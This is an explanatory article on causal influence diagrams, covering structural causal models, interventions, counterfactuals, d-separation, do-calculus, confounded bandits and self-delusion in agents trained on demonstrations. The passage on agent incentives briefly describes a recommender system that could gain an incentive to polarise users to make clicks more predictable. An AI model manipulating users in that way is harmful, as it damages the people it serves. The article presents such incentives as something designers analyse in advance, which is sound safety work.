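# Causal influence diagrams: decisions, interventions and incentives in agent–environment interaction

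## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a picture of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows stand for direct causal influence. Some nodes are decisions, which an agent makes; some are utilities, which the agent tries to maximise; and the rest are chance variables, which the agent does not choose. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s. The causal reading of the arrows draws heavily on later work on causality in statistics and computer science. AI safety researchers now use CIDs to work out how an agent with a given objective would behave.

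A small example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of the ideas. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite one with probability 0.25. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

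Write D for the mouse's choice, X for the square where it ends up, C for the location of the cheese and U for the utility. The arrows are D → X, X → U and C → U. (Kenton and colleagues fold the cheese into the rule for U and draw only D → X → U. A separate node for C changes none of the numbers, and it allows questions about what the mouse knows of the cheese.)

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

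If a fair coin settled D instead of the mouse, the diagram would be an ordinary causal graph. This is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every link is an arrow and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The parents of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X, and its descendants are the variables reachable from X by following arrows.

An arrow shows that one variable directly affects another and leaves open how. A structural causal model (SCM) fills this in. It gives every variable V a function of its parents and of a noise term, which stands for whatever the modeller left out:

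V = f(parents of V, noise of V)

The noise terms are independent of one another and contain all the randomness in the model. Once their values are set, everything else can be calculated. For the mouse, let the noise term for X be a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. The mouse goes where D points if the number is 75 or less, and to the opposite square otherwise. The noise term for C is a second such number, and the cheese is on the right if it is 90 or less. U needs no noise term. It is 1 if X and C are the same square.

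An SCM implies a probability for every combination of values, and that probability splits into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the mouse, this is P(d, x, c, u) = P(d) · P(x | d) · P(c) · P(u | x, c). A graph with this factorisation is a Bayesian network, whose arrows need not represent causes. Shachter illustrates this in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* with a mission that needs a full fuel tank and a gauge that indicates whether the tank is full. One can draw either tank → gauge and tank → mission, or gauge → tank → mission. Both graphs permit the same probability distributions, so no number of gauge readings could distinguish them. Read causally, however, the second graph implies that forcing the needle to "full" would fill the tank.

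### Interventions

The operation that separates the two fuel graphs is the intervention, written do(X = x). It replaces the function for X by the constant x and leaves every other function, and all the noise, as it was. Pearl, in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), justifies this by treating the world as a collection of separate mechanisms, one for each variable, of which an elementary action overrules exactly one. On the graph, the arrows into X disappear. In the factorisation, the factor for X drops out:

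P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of the factors of all variables except X

This holds for combinations of values in which X equals x; all others have probability 0. The standard name for the result is the truncated factorisation (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025, *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*). Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for reasoning about actions from incomplete information, follows from the same definition.

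Pearl illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a barometer. A low reading is evidence about the weather unless someone produced it by tampering with the instrument, but ordinary conditional probability does not distinguish the two cases. The same difference appears in the mouse example. If an onlooker sees the mouse in the right-hand square, the probability that the coin sent it right rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the onlooker puts the mouse there, the probability stays at 0.5, because an intervention on X can affect only the descendants of X, and D is not one of them. The probability of cheese is 0.9 in both cases, and the graph shows where observing and intervening agree in this way.

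A soft intervention is more general. It replaces the function for X with another function of the same parents and noise, which need not be constant. Suppose someone scatters sand on the ice, so the mouse keeps its footing whenever the number is 90 or less instead of 75 or less. D still affects X, and does so more reliably than before. A mouse that goes right will now find the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

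### Counterfactuals

Interventions are about what would happen to mice on this ice in general, while a counterfactual is about one run that has already happened. Suppose the coin sent the mouse right, but the mouse slid left and found nothing there. A counterfactual question is whether the mouse would have got the cheese if the coin had sent it left.

Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) lists the first as abduction, which means inferring the noise from what happened. Here the mouse slipped, so its number was above 75, and the cheese was not on the left, so it was on the right. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) gives the other two steps as action and prediction, which mean performing the intervention do(D = left) and then running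 the altered model with the inferred noise. A mouse that heads left and slips ends up on the right, where the cheese is, so the answer is certainly yes. Without any knowledge of the particular run, do(D = left) gives a probability of only 0.30.

That certainty comes from the functions in the model and does not follow from the probabilities alone. If there were two separate patches of ice, one on each side of the mouse, each with its own independent noise, every probability considered so far would stay the same. But a slip on the right-hand patch would carry no information about the left-hand one, so if it had chosen left, the mouse would have reached the cheese with probability 0.25. No experiment that sends mice left or right can distinguish the two models, because no mouse goes both ways in the same run.

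Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), run into the same difficulty in an example about smoking. A given person could be one of four types: they get lung cancer whether or not they smoke, they don't get it in either case, they get it only if they smoke, or they get it only if they don't. To answer counterfactual questions, the modeller must assign probabilities to these four types, which takes more judgement than estimating how often smokers and non-smokers get lung cancer.

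Counterfactuals can also be nested. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts to a user. The post affects the user's opinions, and both affect whether the user clicks. One can ask how many clicks the usual post would get if the user's opinions were those a different post would have produced. The different post then affects clicks only through the user's opinions, so the nested counterfactual isolates that route of influence.

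### d-separation

Some questions can be answered from the graph alone, without functions or probabilities. One is whether learning X could reveal anything more about Y when certain other variables are already known. The d-separation test answers this by checking whether the known variables block every path between X and Y. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Shachter gives an everyday example of each pattern that a path can contain.

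- **Chain.** Yesterday's stock value affects today's, which affects tomorrow's. In this model, anyone who knows today's value learns nothing about tomorrow's from yesterday's. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- **Fork.** Many coins favour one side when spun. The bias of the coin affects the first spin and also the second, so the first spin is a clue to the second as long as the bias is unknown. Knowing the bias blocks the path.
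- **Collider.** A visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze, which could come from a cold or from an allergy to cats. The two causes have nothing to do with each other until the sneeze. After it, scratches on the furniture suggest a cat, and a cold becomes less likely.

A collider therefore does the opposite of a chain or a fork. It blocks the path by default, and learning its value, or the value of any of its descendants, opens the path. If the known variables block every path between X and Y, they d-separate X from Y, so X and Y are independent given those variables.

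In the mouse's graph, U is a collider on the path from D to C. The coin flip and the cheese's location are independent, but each becomes evidence about the other once an observer learns that the mouse ate. Given that it ate, the probability that the cheese was on the right is 0.96 if the coin sent the mouse right and 0.75 if the coin sent it left.

If the graph separates two variables, they are independent whatever the functions are, but an open path between them only makes dependence possible. In an example from Shachter, a contestant wins a prize if two fair coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, yet seeing only one coin gives no clue to whether the contestant wins. Results that use only the graph can therefore rule out a dependence but can't establish that a particular system has it.

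### Decisions and policies

If we replace the coin with the mouse's own choice, D becomes a decision node. Diagrams conventionally show decision nodes as squares, chance nodes as circles, and utility nodes as diamonds. Utility nodes have no children, and if there are several, the agent cares about their sum.

An arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows that the agent sees the variable the arrow comes from before it decides. The mouse's diagram has no information links because the mouse sets off without seeing the cheese.

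Everitt and colleagues turn the diagram into a model that one can calculate with, the structural causal influence model (SCIM). It consists of a CID, a noise term for every variable, a probability distribution over the noise, and a function for every variable except the decisions. The mouse's SCIM looks like this:

| Variable | Kind | Parents | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, the choice | decision | none | none yet |
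| X, the mouse's position | chance | D | same as D with probability 0.75, otherwise the opposite square |
| C, the cheese's location | chance | none | right with probability 0.9, otherwise left |
| U, the utility | utility | X, C | 1 if X = C, otherwise 0 |

The missing function in the first row is the central feature of a SCIM. Until it is filled in, the probability that the mouse gets the cheese is undefined. The agent fills it in by choosing a policy, which is a function from what it observes, plus a noise term in case it wants to randomise, to what it does. (With a single decision, "decision rule" means the same thing.) Every variable then has a function, so the SCIM has become an ordinary SCM. Interventions, counterfactuals and d-separation apply to it exactly as they did when the decision was made by tossing a coin, which is one of the policies available to the mouse.

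Since the mouse observes nothing, it has only two policies that do not involve chance. "Always go right" succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

"Always go left" gives

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that goes right with probability p has an expected utility of 0.30 + 0.40p. Deciding by a fair coin flip therefore gives 0.50, and going right every time gives the maximum, 0.70. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, so always going right is the only optimal policy here.

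Adding an information link from C to D would let the mouse see the cheese before deciding. It would then have four deterministic policies instead of two, including "go where the cheese is". Everitt and colleagues point out that adding a link into a decision is convenient because the decision has no function for the modeller to rewrite.

The best policy depends on the 0.9 even though no arrow runs from C to D. An arrow there would mean that the agent sees where the cheese is on a particular occasion, whereas the best policy depends on where the cheese usually is. If it were usually on the left, the best policy would be to go left. An ordinary CID does not show this second kind of dependence, so Kenton and colleagues add nodes called mechanism variables to represent it.

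### From decision analysis to trained systems

Influence diagrams began as an alternative to decision trees, which need a branch for every possible sequence of events. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates their first use to 1973, when analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and there were too many scenarios for a tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson wrote the founding paper, which readers had to track down as a 1981 technical report until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, *From the Guest Editor*, 2005). In his retrospective note, *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl judges that the original diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning research because they lacked formal foundations, and that Bayesian networks took their place there.

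The arrows between chance variables in these early diagrams stood for probabilistic dependence. According to Heckerman and Shachter, decision analysts avoided causal language largely because nobody had given them a precise definition of cause. They use a bet on a fair coin to show how leaving out causation can mislead. If the coin is not in the diagram, the chance of winning is one half whether one bets on heads or tails, so a diagram with no arrow from the bet to winning is valid, even though the bet affects who wins. Similarly, if a mouse's cheese is equally likely to be on either side, going left and going right both yield 0.5. An ordinary influence diagram that left out X and C could therefore also leave out the mouse's influence on whether it gets the cheese.

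An influence diagram can also have an arrow between variables that don't influence each other. In another of their examples, a person's genes affect both lung cancer and the state of the heart. If the modeller leaves out the genes, the diagram needs an arrow from lung cancer to the heart to account for the correlation, although neither influences the other. Heckerman and Shachter used the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams in which no decision could change a variable without changing at least one of its parents. This condition rules out missing arrows but allows superfluous ones, so it is weaker than the current usage, in which every arrow reflects a causal influence.

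Pearl remarked in 1994 that most decision analysts assumed causal knowledge in practice, whatever their theory held, and he offered his account of interventions as a way to restore the causal reading. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* explicitly related Pearl's equations to a "canonical form" of influence diagram. In canonical form, anything that a decision affects is a fixed function of its parents, and the uncertainty is in separate nodes that the decision does not affect, much as an SCM represents it with noise terms.

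The statistician Philip Dawid joined the two traditions differently. His diagrams attach a boxed decision node to a variable to show whether someone sets the variable or leaves it to behave as usual. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) observes that a causal graph amounts to a diagram with such a node on every variable, so a modeller who attaches only a few assumes less. Everitt and colleagues also credit Dawid with the SCIM, which he proposed in 2002 as the "functional influence diagram".

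Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people decide, and the optimal policy was their advice. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues apply the same mathematics to machine-learning systems trained on an objective, and treat the optimal policy as a forecast of the system's behaviour. In the recommendation example, the designers want clicks, but they do not want the system to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable. With a diagram of posts, opinions and clicks, they can check before building the system whether the objective gives it an incentive to polarise users.

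Unlike advice, a forecast of this kind requires that training produce something close to an optimal policy and that the diagram match the system the designers built. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the diagram is accurate, and that the resulting errors can carry over into the safety analysis.

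## Is an agent's action an intervention?

An optimal agent compares what would happen under each available action. When a coin sends the mouse left or right, the probability of u is 0.70 both among mice that happened to go right, P(u | D = right), and among mice that someone sent right, P(u | do(D = right)). In other decision problems the two probabilities differ, and using the wrong one can reverse which action is recommended.

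### Seeing a treatment and giving one

Suppose that half of the patients with some disease have a severe form and half have a mild form. Doctors can see which form a patient has, and they mostly treat the severe cases. The treatment helps both groups:

| Form | Share of patients | Share that doctors treat | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
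| Mild | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Write S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery. The arrows are S → T, S → R and T → R. An analyst who has records of treatments and recoveries, but not of severity, might simply compare treated patients with untreated ones. Nine in ten of the treated patients are severe cases, but only one in ten of the untreated:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

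P(recovery | untreated) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

So the treatment looks harmful. An intervention, however, doesn't change how many patients are severe, so each group keeps its weight of one half:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50

A hospital that relied on the first pair of numbers would stop treating people and expect 74% of them to recover, but only 50% would. The recovery rate is 64% under the doctors' current habits and would be 70% if the hospital treated everyone.

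Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, therefore defines the expected utility of an action x with the interventional probability:

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(x)) · U(y), summed over outcomes y

He lists some absurd results of using P(y | x) instead. Patients would avoid going to the doctor, to make it less likely that they are seriously ill. Doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to patients whose gender they did not know. With the hospital's numbers, doctors would likewise treat severe cases and mild cases, but not cases whose severity nobody had checked.

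### The three rules of do-calculus

Do-calculus gives general conditions for changing or removing the do-operator in a probability. Pearl states three rules, each of which applies d-separation to a graph with some arrows deleted. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

- **Rule 1: adding or dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. In other words, one can ignore an observation that is irrelevant to Y once someone has set X.
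- **Rule 2: exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's own influence on Y. If no other open path connects them, setting Z and seeing Z lead to the same prediction.
- **Rule 3: adding or dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. In other words, one can ignore an action that has no effect on Y.

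As an exception in Rule 3, the arrows into a variable in Z stay if that variable is an ancestor of any variable in W in the graph without the arrows into X. For example, a pharmacy's record that it supplied a treatment is evidence of severity if doctors chose who got the treatment based on severity, but not if treatment was assigned by coin flip. Intervening on treatment therefore changes what one can infer about severity from the record, even though treatment has no effect on severity.

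If the hospital's records include severity, Rules 2 and 3 are enough to calculate the effect of treatment from them. Ordinary probability gives

P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | do(t), s) · P(s | do(t)), summed over s

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(r | t, s). Without the arrow T → R, the only path from treatment to recovery goes through severity, which is known. Rule 3 turns the second factor into P(s). Without the arrow S → T, the only path from treatment to severity goes through recovery, a collider that nobody has observed yet. The result is the calculation that gave 0.70 and 0.50:

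P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | t, s) · P(s), summed over s

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) cites proofs that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of the rules can remove every do, the graph and the observational data do not determine the answer. The analyst whose records leave out severity is in this situation. The same records could come from a hospital where the treatment does nothing and 64% of patients recover, if the doctors treated about 42% of those who were going to recover and about 64% of those who weren't.

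According to *Front-door Reducibility* (2025), each rule's condition is also necessary for its equality to hold in every model with a given graph. The equality can still hold in a particular model whose graph fails the condition, for example if the doctors see how severe a case is but ignore it.

### Why conditioning works inside a correct diagram

Within a CID, conditioning on the action often gives the right answer, and Rule 2 explains why. Take a correct CID with a single decision D, and let O be all the variables with information links into D. Then

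P(u | do(d), o) = P(u | d, o)

Rule 2 applies if O d-separates D from U once the arrows out of D are deleted. Every path from D to U then starts backwards along an information link to one of the observations. The link points from that observation to D, so the observation is not a collider on the path, and it blocks the path because the agent knows its value. O therefore d-separates D from U, and the rule applies. Randomising does not change this, because the noise in the agent's policy is independent of all the other noise.

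The right-hand side is defined only if the agent sometimes chooses d after observing o. If the mouse always goes right, P(u | D = left) is undefined, while P(u | do(D = left)) is still 0.30. An agent has to evaluate options it will reject, so the interventional probability is more basic. A modeller who prefers to condition can specify a policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

The proof also assumes that O includes everything that influences the decision, apart from independent noise. Suppose the hospital replaces its doctors with a program that can't see severity. In the program's own CID, the decision has no parents. Once the program chooses the treatments, conditioning and intervening give the same values, 0.70 for treatment and 0.50 for no treatment.

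But the hospital's old records come from doctors who could see severity, so their diagram has an information link from S to T. The path T ← S → R stays open unless severity is known, and the probability of recovery given treatment is 0.54. Both 0.54 and 0.70 are correct values of P(recovery | treated), but under different policies. A program that learned 0.54 from the records and used it to choose treatments would be predicting recovery for the doctors' patients rather than its own. If the program could see severity too, it could safely use the old records, because P(r | t, s) is the same under both policies.

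### How can a choice with causes be an intervention?

An intervention on a decision deletes the arrows into it. In a CID, these arrows are information links, and they are there because what an agent sees influences what it does. If a doctor treats a patient because the case is severe, it is therefore puzzling that the treatment could count as an intervention. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes an action as having a "somewhat contradictory nature" because the agent treats it as statistically independent even though the agent's own decision process produces it.

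Chapter 4 of Pearl's book *Causality* distinguishes acts from actions, according to *causality a chapter by chapter review*, Vaniver's summary on the forum LessWrong. An act is an event with causes in the environment, so it is evidence about them. An action is an option that someone is still considering. It hasn't happened yet, so it can't be evidence of anything. The same behaviour is an action to the agent considering it and becomes an act once the agent has performed it. Someone who sees a commuter running for a train might reasonably infer that the commuter overslept. But it would be silly for the commuter to walk to make it less likely that they had overslept.

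The result about single-decision diagrams supports this distinction. A nurse who sees only that the doctor has ordered the treatment can infer that the case is severe with probability 0.9. The doctor learns nothing about the patient from giving the order, because she already knows the severity that she based it on. More generally, if an agent knows everything that its choice depends on, apart from independent noise, then the choice gives it no further evidence about the causes of the outcome. (Once the agent has acted, the action becomes part of its history, and whether it should then count as evidence is a question about sequences of actions.)

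An intervention can itself have causes. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, considers an experiment in which people take a drug because the experimenters pay them to. The payment causes them to take it but is independent of how much they care about their health, which is the usual reason for taking the drug. The payment can therefore serve as a noise term. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek explain much of the philosophical dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, by distinguishing an event from an action to bring it about.

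#### Regime indicators

The boxed nodes in Dawid's diagrams keep the two ways of getting a treatment separate from the start. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls such a node a regime indicator. The one for treatment, F_T, has three values:

- F_T = 1 means that someone gives the patient the treatment.
- F_T = 0 means that someone withholds it.
- F_T = ∅ means that whoever normally decides is left to decide.

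F_T has no probability distribution because it describes what the decision-maker does rather than something uncertain. We can then write P(r | do(T = 1)) as P(r | F_T = 1), which looks like an ordinary conditional probability. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

The hospital's records come from regime ∅, but the decision is between regimes 1 and 0. The simplest assumption that would connect them is R ⊥ F_T | T, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Under this assumption, once we know which treatment a patient received, recovery does not depend on how they came to receive it. This is false for the hospital, where the probability of recovery after treatment is 0.54 in one regime and 0.70 in the other. However, S ⊥ F_T does hold, because giving the treatment does not alter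 severity, and so does R ⊥ F_T | T, S, because the treatment works equally well on equally ill patients whoever chose it. Together, these two assumptions justify the calculation from records that include severity.

*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) restates the three rules in this notation, which makes Rules 2 and 3 easier to understand. Rule 2 applies when Y doesn't depend on how Z got its value, and Rule 3 applies when Y doesn't depend on whether anyone set Z.

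In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) objects that we need to know the direction of the arrows before we can write down the right independences. Suppose U affects X and Y, and X also affects Y. If we reverse all three arrows, the new graph fits the same observational data, since neither graph implies any independence. But setting X leaves U unchanged in the first graph and Y unchanged in the second. Pearl used regime indicators himself in 1993, but writes that he dropped them because the causal graph already contained the information.

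He also complains that Dawid's approach rules out counterfactuals. Dawid doesn't consider this a loss, because a decision about a new patient only requires the probability of each outcome under each action. The hospital would get the same advice under either approach. But we need the functions in Pearl's models to answer questions like how many clicks a post would get if a different post had shaped the user's opinions.

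#### Policies as soft interventions

The intervention do(treat) gives the treatment to everyone, but a doctor with a policy gives it to some patients and not to others. A policy is better understood as a soft intervention on the decision. It keeps the information link and changes how the decision depends on what the agent sees. Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, considers policies of the form "do x if you see z", as well as ones that do x with some probability. He finds that plain interventions are enough to evaluate both. If π(d | o) is the probability that the policy chooses d after observing o, then

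P(u | policy π) = Σ P(o) · π(d | o) · P(u | do(d), o), summed over o and d

"Treat only the severe cases", for example, leads to a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

This removes most of the puzzle. The doctor's policy makes severity a cause of treatment. While she deliberates, she is comparing policies, and the model does not yet contain one. For a given observation, do(d) describes what would follow if her policy picked d.

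The intervention is on the decision, not on the result the agent wants. The mouse can set D, its choice of direction, but not X, the square where it ends up. If an action has side effects, the diagram needs more arrows out of D to represent them.

### A casino where inclinations matter

An agent may not know everything that influences its choice. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl examine this case in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), using slot machines as an example. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several machines without knowing how often each one pays out. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the standard version in causal terms, with do(x₁), do(x₂) and so on as the available actions, each with its own distribution of rewards.

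The casino has two machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights are blinking half of the time. Left to themselves, sober gamblers play M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they are blinking, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers are unaware of this pattern, but the casino has discovered it and has built machines that can detect who is drunk. These are the probabilities of winning, with an asterisk on the machine that the gambler would naturally choose:

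| Machine | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a trial in which they pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. In the trial, each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. Neither the observational data nor the trial gives any reason to prefer one machine over the other.

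Yet in every column, the machine without the asterisk is better. A gambler who notices which machine she is about to play, and then plays the other one, wins with probability (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. She could work this out without the table. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to M2 would have played it anyway, and such people win 15% of the time. Since everyone sent to M2 won 30% of the time on average, the other half must have won 45% of the time.

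Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule, the regret decision criterion. A standard bandit algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E(Y | do(X = a)), where Y is the reward. Their rule looks for the highest

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

where x is what the agent is inclined to do and Y_{X=a} is the reward it would get by doing a. This is a counterfactual when a and x differ, because it asks how someone who was going to play M1 would do on M2.

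They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays each, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The starting point was Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each machine's payout rate, with its uncertainty, and picks machines in proportion to how likely they are to be the best. One variant also took the player's inclination into account. Another, causal Thompson sampling, used the regret decision criterion and started with the observational data. The scores show regret, the expected winnings lost compared with a player who could see both drunkenness and blinking and always chose the better machine:

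| Algorithm | Regret in the casino | Regret with other payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The 150 is the expected difference between winning 30% and 45% of the time over 1,000 plays. More practice would not help, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard algorithm's regret keeps growing linearly. In the second set of payouts, M1 looks better in the observational data (0.40 against 0.15) and M2 looks slightly better in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time on average.

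Most of the improvement comes from taking the inclination into account at all. Causal Thompson sampling improves further because it starts with data on how often gamblers win when they follow their inclinations. As the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, it only has to learn from scratch what happens when they don't.

The casino example therefore doesn't refute the idea that actions are interventions. A CID for a gambler who notices her inclination needs a node I for it, with an information link I → D. Drunkenness and blinking affect I and the reward, but they affect D only through I. By Rule 2, P(u | do(d), i) = P(u | d, i), as in any other correct single-decision diagram. The standard algorithm goes wrong by using P(u | do(d)), which averages over inclinations and so discards the gambler's only clue. Dawid's distinction between intended and applied treatment allows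 the same solution. Bareinboim and colleagues caution against treating the inclination as just another piece of context, because deciding which variables are safe to condition on takes causal knowledge. In a CID, the arrows have to encode that knowledge.

To collect the necessary data, they propose interrupting agents just before they act, recording what the agents were about to do, and then randomising the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the criterion to problems with a sequence of decisions. Randomising actions this way may be difficult in medicine. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, and proposes learning from whether patients comply with their assigned treatment.

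The advice also depends on inclinations continuing to arise in the same way. Suppose a gambler learns about the casino's trick, feels drawn to M1, and decides on M2. The data don't show that she should now treat M2 as her inclination and switch back to M1, and so on without end. The 45% comes from people whose first impulse depended on drink and blinking lights, whereas her new preference for M2 comes from reasoning about the data.

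## How do interventions work over a sequence of actions and observations?

The mouse, the doctor and the gambler each made one choice. An agent that acts repeatedly builds up a history of observations and actions. To predict what will happen next, it has to work out what it can infer from each kind.

### The interaction loop as a graph

An agent's actions affect what it observes, and its observations affect what it does next. With one node for actions and one for observations, this would be a cycle, which a CID cannot contain. Modellers therefore unroll the loop in time and give every step its own nodes. A₁ can affect O₁, and O₁ can affect A₂, but no arrow points to an earlier step. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, describe the loop with two sets of probabilities, one for each side:

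- **Agent:** P(aₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)
- **Environment:** P(oₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, aₜ)

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses the same loop for language-model agents. The agents' actions include searches and code edits, and their observations are the pages and error messages that come back.

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), is a special case. Suppose the mouse keeps walking along its row of squares and can see the state Sₜ, which consists of its own position and the cheese's position. The arrows are Sₜ → Aₜ, Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ and Sₜ → Rₜ, where each reward Rₜ is a utility node. The decision Aₜ needs only one information link, Sₜ → Aₜ, because Sₜ and Aₜ together d-separate everything earlier from everything later.

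If the mouse can't see the cheese until it gets there, the process is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The state now has an arrow to an observation Oₜ, and the information link runs from Oₜ instead of Sₜ. A single observation no longer captures everything about the past that is relevant to the future. For example, a mouse that found the left-hand square empty two steps ago has a reason to go right, even if its current observation doesn't show that. If the mouse has perfect memory, each decision therefore has information links from all earlier observations and actions.

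*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws reinforcement learning and several proposed safety schemes as CIDs to compare them. But such diagrams can hide important differences. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) draws three steps of an MDP for an agent with a safety layer, and notes that the same diagram also fits the agent without that layer. The two agents differ in their functions, which a CID leaves out.

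### Two doors

A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Demonstrators usually know where it is, and they open the door with the prize 90% of the time. A developer trains a model on records of which door each demonstrator opened and what was behind it. The records do not include what the demonstrators knew.

If the model observes a demonstrator opening the left door, it correctly predicts a prize with probability 0.9. When the model has to play, it picks a door at random, because it has learned that people open each door half of the time. Say it picks the left door. If it treats this choice like any other event in the records, it again predicts a prize with probability 0.9, and it would have done the same for the right door. But a door picked at random has the prize only half of the time.

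Write Θ for the location of the prize. In the demonstrators' diagram, the arrows are Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(prize | A = left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

An intervention deletes the arrow Θ → A, so the choice has no bearing on where the prize is:

P(prize | do(A = left)) = P(Θ = left) = 0.5

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first answer a self-delusion. In its version, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the expert never makes a mistake, so the deluded model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize whichever box it opens.

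In a single round, opening the door corrects the mistake. Over several rounds with less decisive evidence, the mistake can grow. Suppose one door is better than the other throughout: it has a prize in 75% of rounds, and the other door in 25%. Demonstrators still choose the better door 90% of the time. A model opens the left door again and again and finds nothing:

| Times it opened the left door and found nothing | P(left is better), choices treated as evidence | P(left is better), choices treated as interventions |
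|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Each time the model finds the left door empty, the odds in favour of the left are divided by 3. But if choices count as evidence, each choice of the left door also multiplies those odds by 9, so every loss triples the odds and makes the model more confident in the left door.

### The rule for an agent's own history

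The right-hand column follows from the truncated factorisation. The joint probability of the hidden variable and a history of demonstrations is

P(θ, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) = P(θ) · ∏ P(aᵢ | θ, earlier history) · P(oᵢ | θ, earlier history, aᵢ)

Intervening on the actions removes their factors. What remains, rescaled so that it sums to 1 over θ, is what the agent should believe:

P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(oᵢ | θ, earlier history, aᵢ)

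The agent multiplies the probabilities of its observations, given what came before them, and leaves out the probabilities of its actions. The actions still matter because the probability of each observation is conditioned on the actions before it. For example, the agent learns something different from seeing an empty room if it opened the left door than if it opened the right one.

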